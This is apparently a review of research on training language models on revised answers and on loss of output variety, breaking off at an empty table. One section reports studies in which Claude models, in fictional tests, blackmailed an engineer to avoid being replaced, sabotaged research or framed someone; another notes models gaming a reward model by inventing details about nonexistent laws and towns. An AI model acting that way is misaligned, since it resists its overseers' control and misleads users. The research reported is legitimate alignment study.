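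*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) reports what may be such a case. Zhang repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the largest model in the original work. After teaching the model to follow instructions, Zhang had it answer harmful questions, criticise its answers and revise them. Zhang then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. For the second stage, GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers to each question. Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

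The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation marked out of 10, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang attributes this drop to a tendency to decline toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, and the model mostly became worse at continuing a conversation. Its score fell by 0.22 on the first turn and by 1.00 on the second.

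The model had also begun to repeat polite closing lines. At the end of one answer, it repeatedly offered further help and wished the user a great day in nearly the same words, with a smiley after most lines. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis, and concluded that the model had overfitted to the pattern.

The diagnosis is plausible but untested. The loss rewards a student for repeating emojis if its targets do, but this does not explain why the student would also repeat sentences. Zhang observed the fault in the final model, after DPO, and does not report whether it was already present after training on the revisions, so DPO might have strengthened or created it. A direct test would be to remove the emojis, train again and see whether the closing lines disappear. Zhang recommends cleaning the data but leaves that for later work.

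Zhang also suggests that only larger models can improve in this way. One small model cannot establish that, and because the same model wrote the revisions and learned from them, the experiment does not show whether it was weak at writing or at learning. Other evidence suggests that writing is the greater weakness. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters on text that a far more capable model, Claude Opus 5, had written in line with a constitution. The small models became safer, and the researchers do not report any comparable collapse.

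The fixed wording of the requests can also affect what a model learns. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model on answers revised with three templates. The critique template requires a list of changes needed under one principle, and the revision template limits the model to those changes. Together, these should keep each revision focused on the particular fault. But the revision template also requires a short, clear answer that refuses unsafe requests, whatever the critique lists. Those requirements apply to every target, so a model trained on the targets would probably learn to be brief even when brevity wasn't needed. The revision template also forbids references to the original answer. Without that rule, some targets might mention an earlier draft that the user never saw.

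Good revisions are a necessary first step, and developers can check for them before training. In *Statutory AI* (2026), four rounds of critique and revision, with no fine-tuning, reduced the share of answers judged vulnerable by at least 42 percentage points. A second procedure, based on legal rules, reduced it by at least 52 points. Those answers were written with access to the rules, but a model trained on the revisions has to produce such answers without the rules, on prompts for which nobody has provided a revised answer.

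### Reasons that fit the case

The most informative experiments on this come from Kutasov and colleagues, who were trying to fix a serious fault in Claude. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The situations were fictional. In one, a model with access to company email learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Researchers call such tests honeypots, because they tempt the model with an improper way to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

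The researchers first trained the model on examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test. They generated thousands of new honeypots, sampled Claude's responses, and kept about 10,000 that a judge model classified as resisting the temptation. Training on these responses reduced the rate only to 15%. Choosing the responses with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, probably because that model was no better than Claude at recognising proper conduct in these situations.

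They then sampled new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective version told Claude to think about the role of AI in the world, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told Claude to argue openly for changing any rule it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only the responses that resisted, and removed the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

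Both kinds of target ended in the right action but explained it differently. In a sample produced without the instruction, Claude worked through its competing goals at length, then dismissed sabotage in a sentence or two because it would compromise its integrity and create risks. In a sample from a different scenario, produced with the instruction, Claude noted that altering performance data would falsify records and that a company email had forbidden it. It also argued that the performance measure was unfair and planned to object through the proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. By reasons, they mean the explanation the user can read, since the model's private reasoning was switched off in these datasets.

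In their short summary for general readers, Kutasov and colleagues attribute the 3% to "rewriting the responses" to include deliberation about values. However, the technical post describes sampling with a modified prompt, so there was no finished response to rewrite. The result is therefore good evidence for training on a model's own answers given under better instructions, but by itself it is not evidence about revising existing answers.

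Their second dataset does test revision. In it, the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, for example on whether to bend a rule or avoid oversight to reach a reasonable goal. Claude invented the situations from sections of its constitution, wrote the prompts and rewrote them to sound more natural. It was then told to follow the constitution when answering each prompt. A new instance of Claude read the whole conversation and the relevant section, then rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for these steps, so the student learned from revisions written by the same model.

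| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (million tokens) | Misaligned behaviour on honeypots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, sampled with an added instruction | 29 | about 3 |
| More honeypots of the same kind | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users, all steps | 3 | about 1 |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 3 | 2 |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 3 | 19 |

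The full advice dataset matched the best honeypot data with less than 1/28 as much text. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite. This is the clearest evidence that revising answers against a written principle can make them far better training targets.

The final rewrite's contribution is less clear. The unrevised advice had also come from a prompt that encouraged Claude to follow the constitution, and with the honeypot data, adding an instruction had been enough to lower the rate to 3%. Perhaps the honeypot data could work with less careful answers because it resembled the test, while the advice had to teach something general enough to apply when Claude itself faced the temptation. The datasets also differed in size and in the wording of the instruction. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a comparison with a rewrite that improved the answers without reference to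 the constitution, so some of the gain may have come from longer or more polished answers.

The one answer published in full is specific to its question. A security architect for a power grid asks how far to relax a rule that requires human approval before automated defences disrupt more than 10% of the network. Claude asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, suggests automatic action for steps that are easy to reverse, and asks whether faster approval would solve the problem without a new limit. Specificity also helped in refusals, where models learned more from reasons that named the requested action than from general warnings. However, Claude declines to recommend a figure to the architect, who had asked for one. If many of the revised answers did that, a student model might learn to leave the hard part of a question to someone else, and honeypot tests would not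 detect it.

The researchers checked the prompts for formulaic writing. They told Claude to vary the openings, because too many system prompts began with "You are", and to avoid users who introduced themselves by name or explained too much. Skipping this step raised the rate only from about 1% to 2%, within the margin of error. They do not describe a similar check for repeated phrases in the answers.

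### Better content or just new wording?

Lowet and Kurzeja came closer to separating the effect of the principles from that of the rest of the procedure. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories about AI characters, based on Claude's constitution. It then wrote a second set in nearly the same way from a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. As in the honeypot experiment, the final responses were new answers sampled with the relevant section in the prompt, rather than edits of earlier ones. The researchers used each set to train small add-ons for other models, either a few extra weights or an adjustment to the model's activations, and tested them mostly on Qwen3.5-4B.

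Models trained on the constitution became harder to trick into harmful answers, even though the data contained no harmful requests, while models trained on the handbook became easier to trick. Training on polished, carefully prepared text without the right content therefore did some harm. When attackers adapted their requests over several turns, the constitution-based add-ons raised the share of successful defences by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the effect of the handbook from that of the constitution doubled this gain to about 30 points.

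The subtraction raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and somewhat lowered scores for programming and tool use. The effects were smaller and less consistent in three other model families. In one group of tests for misaligned behaviour, Opus 5 was also the judge, and it may have favoured conduct that resembled its own writing. That objection does not apply to the attacks, which a smaller model graded.

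Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, asked what a rewriter should do with bad training data. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. In other versions of the data, he deleted some of the bad advice or had a small Gemini model rewrite it. The trained model wrote none of this text, but the experiment is one of the few on rewriting that change only how the selected rows are treated.

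The table shows the percentage of coherent answers to 56 general questions that a judge found misaligned. The figure was 28.5% with the bad advice left unchanged.

| Treatment of the selected advice | 10% selected | 25% selected | 50% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 28.4 | 26.8 | 26.3 |
| Corrected | 24.8 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| Paraphrased, with the errors kept | 29.6 | not tested | not tested |

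Correcting the advice worked much better than deleting it, and the advantage grew with the number of corrections. If the benefit came merely from having a second model reword the text, paraphrasing should have helped too. Across three training runs, the estimated effect of paraphrasing was +1.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to +3.3), which is inconclusive but leaves room for a small benefit. The paraphrases also changed the advice in places. One changed the description of a practice from "often considered harmless" to "completely safe", which would tend to make a model worse.

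In a test by Epifano, telling the rewriter to be safe did not detectably reduce misalignment in the trained model. Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles, pets and home repairs. When the rewriter received only a neutral instruction, 21.8% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. When it was told to write as a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm, the figure was 0.85 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

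This differs from the large effect of Claude's added instruction, probably because the prompts were different. Honeypots and difficult requests for advice call for judgments such as weighing honesty against loyalty, but a question about a bicycle gives a writer little opportunity to do that, so an instruction to be ethical changes the answer very little. If so, a principle improves the targets only when it is relevant to the prompt, and applying it to every answer would mostly add words.

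Epifano's results also suggest that revising the faulty answers themselves is not always necessary. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice and adding correct answers to new medical questions brought the rate to 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. In a separate experiment, he briefly trained models further after they had learned the bad advice. Corrections of the original advice reduced the rate to 2.4% and correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%, while ordinary conversations reduced it only to 14.9%. Much of the benefit of correction may therefore come from training on good answers in the same field, whether or not they are revisions of faulty ones.

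These experiments changed very few weights in each model, and most used only three training runs. Epifano also notes that a model can pass the 56 questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data.

### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Tests of revision have the same limitation, because a model may learn how to act in one kind of scenario without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on their honeypots suppressed blackmail. In a broader automated audit, however, the model trained on the small advice dataset showed the least misaligned behaviour overall, even compared with models trained on 10 or 28 times as much honeypot data. Anthropic had also trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved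 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did, which a test for blackmail alone would have missed.

The advice data had the advantage of looking nothing like the test. In the data, a user asked for help in a conversation, whereas in the test Claude acted alone with access to email and other tools. Success on the test is therefore hard to explain by a memorised phrase or by recognition of the scene.

Training on text other than revised answers also improved behavior in situations unlike the training text. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. A large collection of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. When they then applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a smaller Claude model, the versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better. They caution that their tests cover a limited set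 of situations and that they do not fully understand why the methods work.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tried to give three small open models a lasting character. They wrote 11 short constitutions in the first person, each for a different persona, such as a sarcastic assistant, a loving one or one that secretly gives harmful advice. A larger model, given the constitution, wrote new answers to prompts rather than revising the small models' answers. The researchers then used DPO to train each small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The small models then wrote 10,000 reflections on their new character and held 2,000 conversations with themselves, and the researchers fine-tuned them on this text without editing it.

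The second step made the models keep their personas more reliably. In one test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to identify the intended persona from the continuation. Its score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after the first step to 0.95 after both for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.66 to 0.86 and from 0.84 to 0.95 for the other two models. A judge model also found the answers more coherent after both steps about three quarters of the time or more.

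This shows that a trained manner can persist in new conversations, but not that the model has good judgment. The classifier recognises a persona by how an answer reads, so a model that is sarcastic about everything would score well. Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes manner more than content. The models also grew more alike. The correlation between their rankings of about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. Some convergence is expected, because all three had learned from the same teacher.

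The researchers found that the conversations were far more varied than the reflections, which came from only ten prompts, and that including the conversations made the trained models less repetitive. They give no figures for this. They also report little or no loss of general ability, except with the harmful persona, but the results were uneven. With the loving constitution, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 59.5% to 70.0% on a test of common sense. It fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and a developer who wanted a kinder assistant might not think to check for that.

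OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results on changing a model's behaviour across situations. OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before the usual training as an assistant. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in situations like those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, the kind of document made no substantial difference. This seems to contradict the lasting benefit that Kutasov and colleagues found, but the two companies used different models, documents and later training, and neither experiment shows which of these mattered.

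Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice and honeypots that Anthropic had published seven months earlier, because training on the honeypot data worked mainly in situations like those in the data. Training on the advice data generalized better, but Kutasov and colleagues learned this only by testing the model on tasks unlike those in the data.

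## Stylistic collapse in one round and over many

Zhang's Llama model, which ended an answer by repeating the same good wishes, is an obvious case of stylistic collapse. Collapse is usually harder to see, because each answer reads well by itself and the sameness appears only across many answers. Models can also lose variety when they train on unedited text, so a rewrite rule causes only the loss beyond that.

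### Measuring variety

Researchers compare either several answers to one prompt or answers to many prompts. The table lists the most common kinds of measure.

| What varies | Typical measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Distinct-n: different n-word sequences as a share of all n-word sequences. Self-BLEU: overlap between each text and the others (high means little variety) | The same content in new words |
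| Syntax | Frequency of questions, passives, relative clauses and so on | Repetition of ideas |
| Meaning | Average of 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings, over all pairs of answers | Answers on one subject that disagree |
| Form | Share of answers with the same wording or layout | Anything below the threshold for "the same" |

Since these can move in opposite directions, a claim that a model has collapsed means little without the measure behind it.

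### One rule applied to every target

Suppose a model has four ways of opening its answers, which it uses 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The probability that two randomly drawn answers open the same way is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. A developer then writes a rule that replaces the opening with "As far as I know". The table shows how a student that learned the targets perfectly would open its answers.

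| Training targets | Different openings | Chance that two answers open alike | Entropy of the opening (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4 | 30% | 1.85 |
| Rule applied to every answer | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Rule applied to a random half | 5 | 33% | 1.92 |
| Rule applied to a random half, for five rounds | 5 | 94% | 0.26 |

When the rule applies to every answer, it removes all the variety from the opening in one round. When it applies to half of them, entropy rises slightly at first because the rule adds a fifth opening, so a test after the first round would miss the later collapse. If the developer samples from each new student and repeats the process, the share of answers with the phrase goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and reaches 97% by the fifth round.

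If the rule put the phrase before the old opening instead of replacing it, the full answers would keep all their entropy even though they all began with the same five words. Entropy is therefore worth measuring in the part of the answer that the rule changes as well as in the whole answer.

### Self-training without a rule

The natural baseline is a model trained repeatedly on its own unedited text. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, did this with five older models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them once. Liu followed them for eleven generations, counting the original as the first. The table shows how much the frequency of some features changed in two of the models.

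| Feature | GPT-2, 124 million (%) | Pythia, 1.4 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | +126 | +109 |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44 | +293 |
| Passive voice | −56 | −50 |
| Subjunctives | −53 | −44 |
| Relative clauses | −28 | −11 |
| Question marks | −92 | +44 |
| Parentheses | −57 | +723 |

GPT-2 also used 29% more dashes. Both models used more connectives and hedges and fewer passives, but their use of questions and parentheses changed in opposite directions. Liu attributes Pythia's parentheses to a drift into the bracket-heavy style of internet forums.

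Questions nearly disappeared from GPT-2's writing, even as it appeared to become richer by several standard measures. Its words grew 25% longer, and the share of different words in each 100-word stretch rose by 10%, though the sampling program's penalty on repetition may have contributed to the second increase. A developer who tracked only word variety would have missed the loss of questions.

Liu proposes that a construction fades faster the more nested grammatical choices it requires. If a model makes each choice correctly with probability 0.9, it gets three in a row right only 73% of the time, and the next model trains on text with that shortfall. Across 17 features and five models, the number of nested choices correlated at 0.54 with the rate of decline. A feature's original frequency, the main factor in the usual account of collapse, correlated at only 0.23.

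The evidence for this explanation is moderate. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37 and could be due to chance, and three shorter repeats gave values from 0.09 to 0.18. All the prompts were openings of plain statements, so the models may have lost questions partly because they settled into writing essays. But further training alone doesn't explain the shift, because GPT-2's style hardly changed when Liu trained it on fresh human text for the same number of rounds.

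When Liu sampled from the full distribution for five generations, without discarding unlikely tokens, features that need an embedded clause fell by 27% on average and surface markers fell by about 11%. The growth in hedges and connectives under other settings therefore depended on the sampling method, but clause structure declined either way. Sumit and colleagues found that entropy stayed flat under similar conditions, but a model can exchange one construction for another without changing the entropy.

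### Model collapse and real data

Research on repeated self-training began with a more drastic worry, that models trained on the output of earlier models lose the tails of the distribution, meaning its rare words and ideas. Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), they demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a very small language model, and traced it to finite samples, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfect training.

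A finite sample can miss a rare expression by chance. If one text in 3,000 contains some expression, a sample of 3,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it. A student that copied the sample exactly would then never use that expression, and neither would any later student. Real networks generalise from related text, so they may lose rare expressions more slowly.

Complete collapse takes much longer than the loss of rare items. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is just a table of frequencies, re-estimated each round from D samples of the previous round's model. The expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution, so with thousands of samples it takes thousands of rounds. They conclude that, if this model is taken at face value, total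 collapse is virtually no threat at present, although the tails may disappear much sooner.

Most of these experiments replaced the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and found that collapse no longer occurred. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which models collapsed even when trained on a mix of human and generated data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. One way to reconcile some of these findings, offered in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), is that enough human data can prevent collapse but small fixed proportions seem to be too little. Researchers have not agreed on how much is enough.

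Rewriting a model's answers once and mixing in other data is very different from ten rounds of pure self-training, so the variety lost in ordinary post-training is more relevant to a developer taking the first approach.

### Where post-training narrows a model

Post-training is the series of stages that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output variety after each stage for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The table shows how much the spread of meanings changed, as a percentage of the base model's spread.

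| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before it answers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two other models, and nearly all of its loss of variety occurred at that stage. Turning off its reasoning during use did not restore the variety. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on answers from several GPT models, which restored a median of 40% of what Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader range of sources. That is plausible, but the new data also left out reasoning traces and added function calls, and a narrow model might regain some variety from any change of data. Both versions ended up about equally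 narrow.

They lost variety of content rather than of words. On story prompts, Think's score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its spread of meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

A model that makes fewer mistakes also gives less varied answers, and that loss of variety is harmless. To separate it from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the spread of all the answers and the spread of the correct ones. If the first fell by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, for example, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers. This narrowing made up 83% of the loss on tests of instructions about form, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the basic programming problems of MBPP, and under 10% on HumanEval. Even on HumanEval, Think's correct programs were much alike by a measure based on program structure.

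True narrowing reduces the benefit of voting, in which a developer samples many answers and takes the most common one. Two versions of the model each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting added 15 percentage points for the version with twice as much variety among its correct answers, and 7 for the other. Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is a popular misconception, as happened with every version on TruthfulQA.

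Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that instruction tuning does not cause the typical style of AI writing. He compared the output of 13 models with human text on 24 features. On average, the models used headers 169 times as often as people and semicolons 3% as often. Four of the models were instruction-tuned versions of others in the set, and none of the four pairs differed significantly.

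This is weak evidence that tuning has no effect. In three of the four pairs, the average overuse of features was higher after tuning, and in one it rose from 8 times the human rate to 105 times. With only 24 features, a few of which have very large values, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. Mahapatra found fewer dashes than in human text, which is compatible with the increase Liu found because Liu measured change from the model's own starting rate.

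Mahapatra then trained small models from scratch with an added reward for high entropy, and recommends the strongest setting he tried. That setting raised Distinct-4 from 0.28 to 0.80 but also perplexity from 48 to 787, so the model became far worse at predicting text. The weakest setting brought the style features closest to human rates, with a perplexity of only 54. Random text would score very well on Distinct-4, so gains in variety need to be checked alongside quality.

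### Chat templates and identical refusals

Some of the narrowness depends on a fixed cue in the prompt. Chat models receive each conversation inside a chat template, which is markup that shows whose turn it is. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same tasks with the full markup and as bare instructions. The bare instructions produced more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, the spread of meanings in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations doubled without the markup, from 0.19 to 0.38. When asked for random news with the markup in place, one model wrote mostly about science.

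The models had seen this markup around their post-training examples, so it probably signals them to answer in the style of those examples. Picking the markup at random from several chat formats did not reliably help. All the formats had the same structure of labelled turns, much as Kim and Kim's 15 refusals all appeared with the same kind of prompt. Raising the temperature also added less variety with the markup than without it.

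Leaving out the markup only at the time of use lowered accuracy on school arithmetic. A Llama-3.2-3B model that Yun and colleagues had fine-tuned with the markup scored 39% when prompts included it and 24% with bare instructions. When they fine-tuned the model on bare instructions from the start, it scored 44%, and its output was more varied than the standard model's on eight of nine tasks. It did slightly worse at programming.

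Refusals can be highly uniform even in a widely used product. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests, ranging from violent crime to copyright infringement, to each of 16 models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused 144 times without giving a reason, and 72% of those refusals consisted of the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

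Newer models give reasons more often. GPT-5.3 gave no reason in 9% of its refusals, compared with 92% for GPT-4o, and apologised in 4%, compared with 94%. It had other habits, such as offering different help in 85% of refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's refusals were uniform because its safety training was cruder. A stock refusal in the training targets would explain the uniformity well, but so would preference training that rewarded one safe sentence, and we can't tell these apart from the outputs alone.

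### What a rule adds to self-training

Nobody appears to have isolated how much variety a rewrite rule removes beyond what self-training removes anyway. To test this directly, researchers could sample answers from one model, then train one copy of it on the raw answers and another on the rewritten ones, using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of passes. They could train a third copy on answers with edits of the same size but varied wording, to check whether the loss of variety comes from the rule's uniformity or from editing in general. They would then need to repeat this for several rounds.

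The closest thing to such a test for a single round is Kim and Kim's comparison of training on refusals with and without an apology. Training with the apology made the model open almost every refusal the same way. Neither set of targets was the student's raw output, so the result shows the effect of the phrase but not how it compares with self-training.

Work on self-distillation suggests that rewriting rules that draw on a correct answer may reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) used a teacher that sees one of the model's own correct answers as a demonstration while it scores a new attempt. They prove that the best student gives more weight to attempts that the demonstration makes more likely. Since the demonstrations are sampled from the model, the correct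 solution it produces most often is also the most common demonstration and gains the most. On science questions and a task about finding paths through a network, their students matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in average accuracy, but they gained less from extra attempts and failed on new problems that called for different strategies.

Smaller edits may do less harm. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared self-distillation over whole answers with a method that reflects on each attempt and corrects only part of it. The second method gave Qwen3-4B a higher Distinct-2 on all five tasks and an average score of 72.8%, compared with 67.0% for whole-answer self-distillation. Because the method changed two things at once, the gain in variety may not come only from the smaller edits.

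A fixed rule can also make a model's output more varied. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model makes several attempts at a problem in one context, where it can see its earlier attempts. The developer then removes those earlier attempts from the context and trains the model on each attempt as if it had come first. With this mechanical edit, the trained model produced more varied answers without any reward or check for correctness.

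The loss explains why. In the example with four openings, a model that never repeated itself would use each opening once in four attempts, so each would appear in 25% of the targets. The targets would have an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 1.85 for ordinary samples. A fixed rule can therefore narrow or broaden a model, depending on whether the targets are less or more varied than the model's usual answers.

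### Text from several models

If targets from one source are too uniform, an obvious remedy is to use several. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two Llama-3.1 models on answers to the same general questions from either the model itself (single-source), four models of similar size (mixed), or people. They then measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the original model. The table gives the average perplexity, where lower means more predictable.

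| Source of the training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| The model itself | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

The second row is also a baseline for unedited self-training. After three passes over its own answers, each model was only slightly more predictable, so one round of self-training seems to narrow a modern chat model far less than ten rounds narrowed GPT-2. If a rewrite rule caused a large loss of variety in one round, self-training alone would probably not explain it.

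Mixed sources reversed the small decline, though their effect was much smaller than that of human text. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of this, because text from a model that had learned one other model's habits would also have high perplexity under the original Llama. Better evidence comes from how well the trained models could predict answers written by people. The 8-billion-parameter model predicted them better after training on mixed text than it did before any training or after training on its own text. Schaffelder and Gatt also report that mixed sources preserved word variety.

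This suggests that a developer who uses a model to rewrite answers should use several rewriters. However, more of the text would then be unlike the student's own, and familiar wording was a large part of the reason for starting from the student's answers.

### Narrowing that developers want

A base model's varied outputs include wrong answers, abrupt changes of subject and text in the wrong genre. Post-training is largely meant to remove these, and removing them is why Zhang and colleagues' programming model improved when it trained on truncated samples. People who ask for a summary usually want a consistent format, and few people would benefit from more creative refusals.

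In a study of fiction, *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from four training stages continue more than 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker*. The base model's style varied six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did, so some narrowing was clearly needed. Variation fell to 0.84 of the human level after SFT and to about half the human level after DPO. Part of the change at the SFT stage may come from the chat markup, which the base model did not receive.

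Li, Zhu and colleagues distinguish this from good editing, which they say would have brought the text closer to the published stories. The model instead overshot them, with the share of sentences dominated by conflict falling from 47% in the base model to 7.5% in the final model, compared with about 20% for the human authors. As the model's range of styles shrank, its average style also moved further from the magazine's. The researchers did not test whether readers find the results flat.

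The final model continued stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a public website in almost the same style, although the human-written *New Yorker* stories differed sharply in style from those in the other two groups.

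## Checking a rewrite rule and choosing a better training signal

A fault in a rewrite rule takes much less effort to find before training than after it. A developer can run the rule on stored outputs and read what changed, then train a few small models on the rewritten outputs to see what they learn. If they learn a shortcut or a narrower style, the developer can use a training method that focuses more of the training signal on the part of the answer that should change.

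### Auditing the rule

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, wrote eight rules that each delete one kind of padding from a model's answer and leave the rest unchanged. They ran the rules on 46,500 outputs and checked the deletions.

| What the rule deletes | Outputs changed | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 66.6% | No content removed |
| Closing summaries | 23.5% | No answer line removed in 10,907 rewrites |
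| Repeated sentences | 7.4% | No wrong deletions found |
| Lists of resources | 5.8% | No wrong deletions found |
| Disclaimers | 4.7% | 87% of the removed sentences were disclaimers |
| Template phrases | 2.8% | None of 10 wrong |
| Restatements of the prompt | 1.5% | 3 of 20 borderline |
| Praise of its own answer | 0.3% | No wrong deletions found |

The larger the share of outputs a rule changes, the more it could shape the student model. A rule that changes two thirds of the targets will affect the student's style almost everywhere, while one that changes 0.3% may have little effect.

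A closing summary often contains the final answer, so a rule that deletes summaries could also delete the answer. The researchers checked all 10,907 rewrites and found no case where this happened. The check covered only answer lines, so it would not detect the loss of a caveat that appeared only in the summary.

The disclaimer rule was less accurate, with an error rate of 13%. It changed about 2,200 outputs, so even if it deleted only one sentence from each, nearly 300 deletions were wrong. If the outputs are used as training targets, the correct deletions need checking too. For example, "I am assuming that you do not cross a time zone" looks much like a disclaimer, but a user might need it.

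A small check can miss a high error rate. Even if a rule is wrong 26% of the time, a check of 10 rewrites has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a developer would have to read about 300 rewrites without finding a mistake. Reading even a few is still useful. Wang and colleagues tightened five rules after reading 110 rewrites, and then read 71 more. They also found that another rule, meant to catch remarks addressed to a grader, had matched legitimate text in all 20 cases they read.

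The researchers used these rules to measure padding, not to make training targets. They had trained small models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They used two stronger reward models as the standard of true quality. They counted any reward that these two did not support as unearned, and measured how much of it disappeared when a rule deleted the padding.

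Together, the rules explained only 6% to 30% of the unearned reward that the models gained in training. Much of the rest came from behaviour that a deletion rule cannot detect. Models trained against one reward model invented details about 97% to 100% of the nonexistent laws, novels and towns they were asked about. Models trained against another left 67% or 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, depending on the model. Closing summaries were not padding in most cases, because the stronger reward models rewarded them more than the weaker ones did. Deleting them to improve the training data could have made it worse.

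Another useful check is whether training improves on the rule alone. *LeanPolish* (2026) trained models to shorten computer-checked mathematical proofs. On one set of competition problems, a rule that deleted steps without using a model achieved 90% of the trained model's savings. Training helped much more where a step needed a replacement. Untrained models succeeded in 0% to 18% of those places, and trained models in 42% to 79%.

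### Comparing four training sets

An audit of the targets doesn't show what a model learns from them. To find out, a developer could train copies of the same model on four versions of the data. Suppose the rule adds a sentence of advice to each answer, such as "Check the live timetable before you plan a connection."

1. The first set contains the model's own outputs, unedited.
2. In the second, each output gains a neutral sentence as long as the advice.
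3. The third contains the real rewrites.
4. The fourth contains the same advice, shuffled among the questions, so that the answer about the train might end with advice to check the oven.

The table shows what the developer could learn from each comparison.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
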